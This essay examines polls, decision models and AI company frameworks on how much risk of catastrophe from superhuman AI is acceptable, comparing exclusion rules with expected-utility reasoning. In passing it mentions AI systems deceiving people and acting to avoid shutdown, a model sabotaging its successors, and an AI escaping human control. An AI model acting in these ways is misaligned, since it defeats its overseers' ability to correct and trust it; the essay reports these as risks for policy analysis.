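The most detailed poll on whether anyone should build superhuman AI comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the dangers of advanced technology. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes the survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025 with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read that superhuman AI would significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks, that its supporters expected enormous benefits, and that its critics warned of extreme risks.

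In the survey reported in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 30 percent of respondents said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. About 34 percent would allow it only once it was safe and controllable, so 64 percent in total gave one of these two answers. Only 5 percent wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible. In answer to other questions, 64 percent supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe, and 73 percent supported slow and heavily regulated development.

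Most Americans would rule out superhuman AI until it passes a test of safety. This resembles an exclusion rule, but the survey had no question about how safe the AI would have to be. A respondent who would accept a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and one who would accept none could have chosen the same answer. Respondents' views on benefits and risks are also compatible with almost any decision rule, because they judged each reason separately and did not weigh one against another. 67 percent thought that solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66 percent thought that possible human extinction was a good reason not to.

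Some of the other results also need careful interpretation. Among respondents who worked in AI, 52 percent supported unrestricted development, and an even larger share supported heavily regulated development. Since both shares are above half, at least a few people must have supported both, which suggests that some respondents agreed with whatever proposal they were reading.

The survey also reports that people who know more about AI are more cautious. Of those who scored high on a test of their knowledge of current AI abilities, 72 percent wanted to ban or delay superhuman AI, compared with 49 percent of those who scored low. But the test gave credit for knowing that AI systems can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so people who had been following the dangers would tend to score well. The pattern was reversed for self-rated knowledge, with more than a third of those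 who favoured continued development claiming advanced or expert knowledge.

Polls by other organisations in 2025 had similar but less striking results. The Future of Life Institute cites a March YouGov poll in which 37 percent of American adults were concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race, and an April Quinnipiac University poll in which 44 percent expected AI to do more harm than good and 38 percent expected the opposite. In a Pew Research study, also from April, 59 percent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

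This is good evidence that the public has not consented to a race to build superhuman AI, which matters a great deal if Häggström is right that companies need democratic consent. It is much weaker evidence about how large a risk is acceptable, because most respondents had only a basic or working knowledge of the subject and all lived in one country, while the risk would affect everyone.

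## What models of launching advanced AI recommend

In the polls, people judged the benefits and dangers of superhuman AI separately. Philosophers and economists have built models to weigh the two and calculate when, if ever, launching such AI would be worthwhile. The models discussed here contain no exclusion rule. Adding one shows how much expected utility the rule would sacrifice and when it would make no difference.

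### Forty years or 1,400

The simplest model comes from Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. It considers only people who are alive now, and mainly how long they can expect to live. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

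$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40, \quad \text{or} \quad x < 97\%$$

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the highest worthwhile risk would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery, which also raises the question of when to operate. Without the operation, a patient with severe heart disease has a small chance of dying on any given day but will probably die within months. If a more skilful surgeon may soon be available, the patient has a reason to wait, but not for too long.

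An exclusion rule leads to a very different recommendation. If the choice is between launching now, at a 2 percent risk, and never launching, a rule with a 1 percent limit forbids the launch. The average person then has 40 years left to live instead of an expected 1,372.

### How long to wait

In practice, developers could also wait while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk starts at $p_0$ and falls at a steady rate *r*, so a launch after *t* years has a risk of $P(t) = p_0e^{-rt}$. People die at a yearly rate of $m_0 = 1/40$ before the launch and $m_1 = 1/1400$ after a successful one. Life expectancy is then

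$$E(t) = \frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0t}\,\bigl(1-P(t)\bigr)\,\frac{1}{m_1}$$

The first term covers the years before the launch. The second covers the years after it, for people who live to see the launch and survive it. Life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place when the risk has fallen to

$$P^* = \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

or immediately, if the risk is already below that level. The model therefore produces a risk limit of its own, which depends on death rates and the speed of safety research. The table compares it with a fixed limit of 1 percent, for a system that starts with a 50 percent risk.

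| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch | Life expectancy | Wait under a 1% limit | Life expectancy under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 700 years | 389 years | 40 years |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 774 years | 76 years | 240 years |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% | 1,059 years | 18 years | 908 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% | 1,231 years | 5.6 years | 1,209 years |
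| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% | 1,330 years | 1.7 years | 1,330 years |

The exclusion rule does almost no harm if safety research is fast, but if research is slow, nearly everyone now alive dies before the launch. Anyone who proposes a limit on the risk therefore needs some idea of how quickly research can reduce it. Zero tolerance forbids the launch forever, because the risk in this model never reaches zero.

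### Discounting, risk aversion and a late pause

People often care less about distant benefits. If they discount future years at a rate *ρ*, the best risk at launch becomes $(m_0-m_1)/(m_0+\rho+r)$. With a discount rate of 3 percent and a risk that falls by 5 percent a year, they should launch after about 15 years, at a risk of 23 percent. Without discounting, they should launch after about 9 years, at 32 percent. If they discount at 3 percent but life after the launch would also be twice as good, they would lose more by waiting and should launch after about 6 years, at 37 percent. Even an infinitely better life wouldn't raise the best launch risk above 52 percent, because people would still gain by waiting for a safer launch.

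Few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years. Bostrom allows for this with a utility function in which each extra year adds a little less than the one before, with the curvature taken from research in health economics. This makes the best waits longer, but not drastically. If lifespans were fixed at 40 and 1,400 years, the same curvature would lower the highest acceptable risk from 97 percent to about 93. This curvature is mild, and someone who thought a 1,400-year life only twice as good as a 40-year one would accept a risk of at most 50 percent.

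A more detailed version of the model separates the time before anyone can build the system from the time between building it and launching it. Bostrom expects safety research to be fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly and use it to help with their work. He expects progress to slow after a year or so, once they have solved the easier problems. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before launching it.

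The best plan also depends on what tests show during the pause. In Bostrom's model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk of catastrophe. Such tests help identify very dangerous systems, but they would do little to help a regulator enforce a 1 percent limit on that risk. A system with a 5 percent risk would pass a test 95 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for a system with a 1 percent risk.

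People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch. If the risk falls by 5 percent a year, then under the timing formula a person with 5 years left should favour launching at a risk of 79 percent, while a person with 60 years left should wait until it is 23 percent. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore justify an earlier launch. But a majority in good health could reasonably object to a gamble with their lives that mainly helps other people.

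### Objections to Bostrom's model

Häggström objects that Bostrom's model leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom had emphasised for two decades. Bostrom states this restriction openly and leaves the wider question for later work, but Häggström calls the statement "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions. The omission makes a large difference. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations could wait about 22 years instead of 9, which would reduce the risk at launch from 32 percent to 16 percent.

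Häggström also argues that the model replaces people's preferences with a measure of their well-being. Many people want humanity to continue, or want their grandchildren to grow up in a world they recognise. Bostrom discusses concern for others, but only for people already alive, and he thinks its effects roughly cancel out, since the young also care about the old. Häggström considers it paternalistic to give people a chance of very long lives at a risk most of them would refuse, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

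Another objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. The model then treats a 97 percent chance of killing everyone the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. Almost everyone would condemn the second plan, but the first seems even worse to anyone who cares about the future, because the survivors of the second could rebuild. This is also a problem for an exclusion rule that sets its catastrophe line at extinction, since it would forbid the first plan but not the second.

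Bostrom has replied that the 97 percent figure describes only when launching raises life expectancy, not how much risk is acceptable, and that the simple model ignores distribution and risk aversion. He adds that there may be moral reasons to treat a deliberate massacre differently from allowing a technology to develop, even if the numbers are the same. He thinks counting only existing people may be one part of a more plausible view, but doesn't claim that it is correct.

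This is a fair defence of the simple model but a less convincing one of the whole paper, whose abstract says that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". The model also depends on superintelligence being the main route to much longer lives. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments would justify a longer wait. For example, if people expected age-related decline to slow by 90 percent within five years, they could expect to age less during a 50-year wait for a safer system than they now would in 10 years.

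### Growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones reached more cautious conclusions by asking how much risk people should take to become richer. In the model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published in 2024, AI raises consumption by 10 percent for each year society uses it. Each year of use also carries a probability *δ* of human extinction. Society should keep using AI until

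$$v(c) = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

where *g* is the growth rate and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a year's consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. If *δ* is 1 percent, another year of AI costs the equivalent of 6 percent of consumption and brings 10 percent, so it is worthwhile. If *δ* is 2 percent, the cost is 12 percent and society should stop immediately.

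As people get richer, extra consumption matters less and staying alive matters more, so at some point they should stop using AI even if *δ* is only 1 percent. When they should stop depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. The first three columns of results below are Jones's. The last two show the gain in expected utility over never using AI, first without an exclusion rule and then with a 1 percent limit on total risk.

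| *γ* | Years of use | Final consumption | Total risk | Gain without a limit | Gain with a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% | 11.7% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

When *γ* is 1, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold increase in consumption. But this gamble raises expected utility by only about 12 percent, so even here the case for taking it is not overwhelming. When *γ* is 2 or more, utility has an upper limit, and an exclusion rule sacrifices very little expected utility. Even infinite consumption would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most 14 percent if *γ* is 2, and about 8 percent if it is 3.

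Jones calls the values of 1 and 2 percent for *δ* "completely made up", and raising *δ* from 1 to 2 percent changes the recommendation from 40 years of AI use to none. Nobody can estimate the annual risk from AI precisely enough to distinguish between these values, which supports a margin of safety.

Jones makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer. Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra dollars do, so longer lives can justify much larger risks. Without discounting, doubling everyone's life expectancy would be worth a risk of up to 50 percent. This explains most of the difference between Jones and Bostrom. The case for taking large risks depends much more on AI greatly extending life than on it making people rich.

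### Spending on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will develop advanced AI and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. American government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. On that basis, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3 percent of people.

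The main example has a 1 percent risk of extinction at the end of a decade. Safety spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending equal to a year's output would remove a quarter. Jones calculates that society should still spend 15.8 percent of its output every year, which would reduce the risk to 0.67 percent. This counts only people now alive. If society also valued one future generation of the same size, it should spend 29.5 percent.

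Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with different ones. The best level of spending on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent of output and was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs. In the other third it was almost always zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

The effect of an exclusion rule on these results depends on how strict its limit is. In the main example, a limit of 1 percent has no effect, because every level of spending already meets it. A limit of 0.6 percent raises the required spending from 15.8 to about 23 percent of output. No amount of spending can bring the risk below 0.5 percent, so a limit below that would rule out every option in the model. Under the lexical model, society would have to spend as much as it could without causing some other catastrophe, because each extra dollar slightly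 reduces the risk.

### Dangers that remain without AI

These models of risk and benefit treat life without AI as fairly safe for humanity as a whole, even though individuals die. But pandemics, wars and new weapons could also end humanity. Bostrom describes a 2021 model by D. Binder that weighs these continuing dangers against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. Suppose other causes of extinction have a yearly rate of *h*, and a successful launch would remove them. The probability of humanity surviving both the wait and the launch is then

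$$S(t) = e^{-ht}\,\bigl(1-p_0e^{-rt}\bigr)$$

and it is highest if the launch takes place when the risk has fallen to $h/(h+r)$. The Stern Review's figure of 10 percent per century gives a value of about 0.1 percent a year for *h*. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 5 percent a year, the results are as follows.

| Policy | Wait | Risk at launch | Chance of surviving the wait and the launch |
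|---|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | None | 50% | 50% |
| Maximise life expectancy | 9 years | 32% | 68% |
| Maximise humanity's survival | 63 years | 2% | 92% |
| Limit AI risk to 1% | 76 years | 1% | 91% |

Someone who cares only about survival should therefore be almost as cautious as a 1 percent limit requires. The limit is slightly too strict, because the extra 13 years add more risk from other causes than they remove from AI. A 1 percent limit on the risk of extinction from *any* cause would rule out all four policies and a permanent ban. A lexical rule that counted every cause would choose the third policy.

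Bostrom lists many ways a pause might backfire. Work could move to secret military programmes or less careful countries. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that progress afterwards would be sudden and harder to control. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require something close to a totalitarian government, and a short pause could become permanent. A rule that covers catastrophes from every source must include these possibilities. But Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely they are, so his list can't show that a pause would be more dangerous than a launch.

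An AI system that escaped human control might not destroy humanity. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that even a powerful system with no concern for people might leave them much of what they produce, like a dictator who keeps taxes low enough for subjects to go on working. In Thompson's model, the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the system nor move to a rival one, and the system cares little about the future.

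This argument is weak if machines can eventually produce everything more cheaply than people can, since the system would then have no reason to keep people working. Permanent rule by such a system could still be an existential catastrophe, because it might drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Under an exclusion rule, Thompson's argument would lower the probability of catastrophe much more if only extinction counted as a catastrophe than if the permanent loss of freedom counted too.

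### When a race makes launching rational

The models so far have a single decision-maker, but several companies and countries are developing advanced AI. A developer that waits may find that a rival launches instead. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race between two developers. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *I* the cost of launching, *π* the probability that the system is safe, *D* each side's loss in a catastrophe, and *S* the follower's share of the prize. The leader and follower receive

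$$L = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad F = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

Both expressions contain the same expected loss from catastrophe, so it makes no difference to whether a developer would rather lead or follow. Leading is better whenever

$$V > \frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}$$

however large *D* is. But leading gives a positive expected return only if *V* is greater than $[I+(1-\pi)D]/[(1-S)\pi]$. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". Within it, each developer prefers launching to letting the other launch, although launching has a negative expected return.

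For example, suppose the winner gets the whole prize, worth 100, the leader loses 10 by launching, each side loses 1,000 in a catastrophe, and the system has a 90 percent chance of being safe. The leader can expect 90 − 100 − 10 = −20 and the follower −100. If neither launches, both get 0. Making the catastrophe worse would widen the suicide region, because it would lower the expected payoff from launching without making following any more attractive.

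The conclusion depends on the rival being about to launch. If the rival will launch with probability *q*, waiting has an expected value of −100*q*, so a developer in the example should launch only if *q* is above 20 percent. Tan assumes the race is already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as given. Before a race starts, each side does best to wait if the other waits, so a credible promise to wait could prevent the race.

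The temptation is stronger for developers who think they are more careful than their rivals. If a developer estimates its own risk at 10 percent and its rival's at 20 percent, following is worth −200 instead of −100. Tan calls the difference a "saviour premium" and points out that it grows with the size of the catastrophe. A frightening accident could therefore speed up the race, because each side would be more anxious to stop the other from launching first.

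Tan proposes two remedies. The first is to share the prize. In the example, the loser would need to receive about 48 percent of it for the developers to wait as long as would be best for both. The second is to make the leader liable for twice the loss *D*, or 2,000, if the system proves unsafe. However, no company could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and there might be nobody left to collect the money. Tan therefore suggests that developers pay a deposit, which they would lose if they launched without an independent safety certificate. A deposit of 200 would be enough in the example, because they would lose it whether or not a catastrophe followed.

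### When countries should pause

Pausing looks more attractive in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which models two countries that can each race or pause. A country that races is more likely to reach superintelligence first, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance that everyone loses control of the system. A country that pauses works more slowly, but if it still wins, it does so safely. A safe win is worth 1, and both countries lose *C* in a catastrophe. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage.

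A country should pause if *C* is large enough. The table gives the minimum values, calculated from the formulas of Roussel and colleagues. In the first three rows, the winner takes everything and there is little doubt about what building superintelligence requires.

| Country's position | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Level with the rival | 1.6 | 8.9 |
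| Clearly ahead | Any value | 1.4 |
| Clearly behind | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Level, with more technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Level, with a smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Suppose two countries each think a catastrophe would be *C* times as bad as a safe win would be good. If neither is ahead and *C* is below 1.6, both should race. If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, each should do whatever it expects the other to do, so the result depends on trust. Above 8.9, each should pause even if the other doesn't. If one country is clearly ahead and *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader should pause but the country behind should race to catch up.

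Unlike in Tan's model, a pause here makes catastrophe less likely, so the size of the catastrophe matters. If two evenly matched countries race, the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent. If one pauses, it still has an 18 percent chance of winning safely, so the total risk falls to about 12 percent. In practice, whether a pause by one side reduces the total risk depends on whether the rival would reach superintelligence anyway, and how carefully. Roussel and colleagues assume, probably too optimistically, that a country that pauses is perfectly safe.

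They also argue that governments may soon have good reason to pause, citing polls, open letters and new AI safety institutes as signs that people consider a loss of control worse than they used to. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it mainly shows that more people think a catastrophe is *possible*. The model's result depends on how much worse governments think a catastrophe would be than losing the race, and a government that greatly fears a rival's victory may still prefer to take the risk.

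### One developer's rule and a shared rule

An exclusion rule can have opposite effects in a race, depending on whom it binds and which catastrophes it counts. The table applies four rules to the example of two developers. The first two results columns show what one developer should do if its rival is certain to launch when that developer waits. The last column shows the choice when one rule governs both developers.

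| Rule | Rival's system has a 10% risk | Rival's system has a 20% risk | Rule governs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected utility | Launch | Launch | Wait |
| Limit catastrophes the developer causes to 1% | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Limit catastrophes from any source to 1% | No option passes | No option passes | Wait |
| Minimise catastrophes from any source, then maximise expected utility | Launch | Launch | Wait |

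A developer that counts only the catastrophes it causes must wait, even when waiting raises the total risk of catastrophe from 10 percent to 20 percent. Waiting in that case makes sense only to someone who, like Ronnie in Barrington's example, puts not killing ahead of saving lives.

If a developer instead counts catastrophes from every source and gives absolute priority to avoiding them, it may have to race. Two developers who each think the other is less careful would both conclude they must launch first, and at least one would be wrong. Applying this rule requires an outsider to compare the risks, because each developer has a reason to believe its own system is safer.

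A developer that is ahead can also use its lead to make its system safer. Suppose safety work halves the risk every year and the rival is six months behind. The leader can reduce its risk from 10 percent to about 7 percent by waiting until the rival catches up, but it would need 3.3 years to reach 1 percent. If the rival is then ready to launch a system with a 10 percent risk, a strict limit of 1 percent requires the leader to let the rival launch first, whereas a rule that minimises the total risk allows the leader to launch first at 7 percent. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, but he thinks present leads are only a few months.

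If a limit bound both developers, neither would have to choose between these dangers. In Bostrom's timing model, on the same assumptions, waiting 3.3 years for the risk to fall to 1 percent would reduce life expectancy by less than 2 percent compared with launching at the best time. The loss would be much larger if safety work were slow, but the delay would still reduce the risk.

A shared limit works only if each developer can check that the others are keeping to it. Tan expects monitoring to help while both sides are far from a launch, because a leader that knows it is well ahead can wait. Close to a launch, monitoring could increase the danger, because a developer that learned its rival was about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with an agreement to share the prize, so that coming second is not a disaster.

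## Exclusion rules in AI company policy and law

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published rules for handling dangerous AI systems. The rules name dangerous capabilities, such as being able to help a beginner make a biological weapon, and require stronger safeguards once a system has one. None of them sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. If the safeguards aren't ready, the rules may forbid the company to go ahead, in which case they work as exclusion rules.

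A company has to decide whether to train a new model, whether to let its own staff use it, and whether to release it. Most rules focus on release because it gives criminals access to the model. But spies can steal an unreleased model, and a model that helps design its successors could sabotage them. A rule that covered only release would let a company use a dangerous model internally for as long as it liked.

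### The first frameworks and the Seoul commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, matched levels of AI capability with required safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if progress outpaces safety procedures. The policy made no exception for large benefits, but it allowed Anthropic to loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly.

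OpenAI released a draft of its Preparedness Framework that December. As Häggström describes it, the company tested models in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It rated each area Low, Medium, High or Critical, and the highest of the four became the model's overall rating. OpenAI would release only models rated Medium or below with safeguards in place, and would continue developing only those rated High or below. Because only the highest rating counted, a model just below High in all four areas qualified for release just as a model just below High in one area did, although the first would pose more total risk.

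At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies made a more general promise. Each agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. No benefit could override this promise, so it is a threshold version of the exclusion rule. But the promise is voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models stay below them.

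### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if its rivals did not. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations on its own. It argued that the overall risk depends on what every developer does. In its view, if a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

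The race models discussed earlier show that a pause by one developer can backfire, depending on how rivals respond. Suppose Anthropic's next model carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, and its rivals' models together carry an independent 5 percent. If everyone goes ahead, the total risk is 6.9 percent. If Anthropic pauses and its rivals' risk stays the same, the total falls to 5 percent. The pause increases the total risk only if losing Anthropic's research and influence would push the rivals' risk above 6.9 percent. That could happen, but Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

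Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, still requires delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or roughly double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will hold back until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. But if rivals are close behind and careless, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest, the policy does not require delay.

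Otherwise Anthropic weighs risks against benefits. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the decision. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve. This approach is much closer to maximising expected utility than the 2023 policy was.

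In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) points out that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, a freedom it has always had. Saunders wanted firm rules because a company's leaders may misjudge when an exception is justified, and the freedom to pause doesn't protect against such misjudgement. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider every company's safety promises worthless. In Anthropic's favour, it changed the rule openly instead of quietly deciding that its safeguards were good enough.

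### What the three frameworks cover

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Both revised frameworks keep more of their original structure than Anthropic's policy does.

| Framework | Training | Use inside the company | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Delay highly capable models in the two situations above | Same duty to delay; risk reports cover the most dangerous internal models | Same duty to delay |
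| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards required during development at the Critical level | Tests include major agents that only staff use | Safeguards required first at the High level |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No general rule against training | Safety review before large-scale use of models that could greatly speed up AI research | Safety review first if a model reaches a critical capability level |

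OpenAI and DeepMind also allow for relaxing their safeguards if a rival is less careful. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it announces the change and judges that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. DeepMind added in February 2025 that its use of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. One careless developer could therefore lead all three companies to loosen some of their limits.

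### The pauses of November 2026

Anthropic paused training even though it had dropped its duty to pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym 2026) quotes the explanation that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted better security than it had at the time, as well as better alignment (making a system's goals match what its developers intend).

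This was an exclusion rule because Anthropic ruled out starting training until it had met a higher standard. The company has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new model to develop more capable ones.

The restrictions may have little effect on the pace of AI. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. A 14-day wait before internal use would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, if Anthropic kept to it while AI was speeding up that research. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei recommends,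 would postpone full automation by about two months. A rule on internal use may therefore slow progress more than a longer delay in training, although both estimates are very uncertain.

Amodei opposes a general pause. He accepts that nobody can reduce the risks to zero, but thinks the right choices can make them very small. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises Amodei for asserting this optimistic view without arguing for it. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than the United States' lead over China, and would pause AI research now to make time for an international agreement. The disagreement is largely about how quickly safety research can reduce the risk, which also determined the best waiting time in Bostrom's model.

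### Limits on capability

OpenAI proposed a different kind of rule on the day Amodei's essay appeared. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, but a company could pass each one only after showing that it had sufficient safeguards. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

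In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The proposal would not permanently forbid any level of capability, but a temporary limit can still stop a company if someone else decides whether the safeguards are sufficient.

To measure capability, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text before any further training. If $p_i$ is the probability a model gives to the piece of text that actually comes next at position *i*, its log-perplexity over *N* pieces is

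$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Better predictions give a lower *L*. Companies would agree not to go below a certain *L* until they had met a safety milestone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, who thinks this is better than limiting computing power because companies keep getting more out of the same computers.

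OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that this measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. If companies had agreed on a limit 0.1 below their latest result, they would have had four and a half years to prepare at the old rate but less than eight months at the new one. This is a reason to make each limit depend on safeguards rather than on a date. OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, so rivals could not use the same test without its help.

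Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but objected to using perplexity alone because it doesn't measure what models learn in later training, when reinforcement learning rewards them for solving problems, and because companies could easily manipulate it. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning. These objections are serious, because a company could obey the limit and still make its systems much more dangerous. A limit on several measures would be harder to evade, but none of them measures the probability of catastrophe.

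### What the limit should be

The best-known limit on acceptable risk is Aaronson's "Faust parameter" of 2 percent for AI development as a whole. With 8 billion people alive, that amounts to 160 million expected deaths. By some developers' own estimates, even this limit would already rule out what they are doing. In 2023 Amodei put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, which is 5 to 12.5 times Aaronson's limit. Häggström doesn't give a limit of his own, but thinks the present risk is in double digits and far above any acceptable level.

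A limit on the probability of catastrophe is of little use unless people agree on what counts as one. OpenAI's framework counts the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's policy covers the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A 2 percent limit would be extremely lax for the harms in Anthropic's policy, but perhaps bearable for a disaster that only just met OpenAI's definition.

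In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung propose that a company first decide how much risk is too much, then work out which capabilities would create that much risk. The company would base its decisions mainly on those capabilities, because they are easier to measure than risk. Koessler and her colleagues think regulators should eventually set the risk limits.

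Suppose a company will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 annual chance that somebody uses its model to kill a million people. If it expects 1,000 people a year to try, each attempt may have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of success. The company would then estimate how much biological skill a model would need to push the chance above that limit. If it expected 10,000 people to try, the limit would be ten times stricter. The calculation still relies on guesses, but critics can see which ones to challenge.

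### Why tests cannot show that the risk is low

Häggström thinks that developers should have to prove before release that the risk is small, and that their tests cannot prove this. One problem is that testers can try only a tiny fraction of the situations in which a model will be used. Even if each test were a random sample of real use, a developer would need 149 harmless results in a row to be 95 percent confident that fewer than 2 percent of uses cause harm. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10 million, the figure Price took from aviation, would take about 30 million harmless results, which may be fewer than the number of requests a popular model handles in a day.

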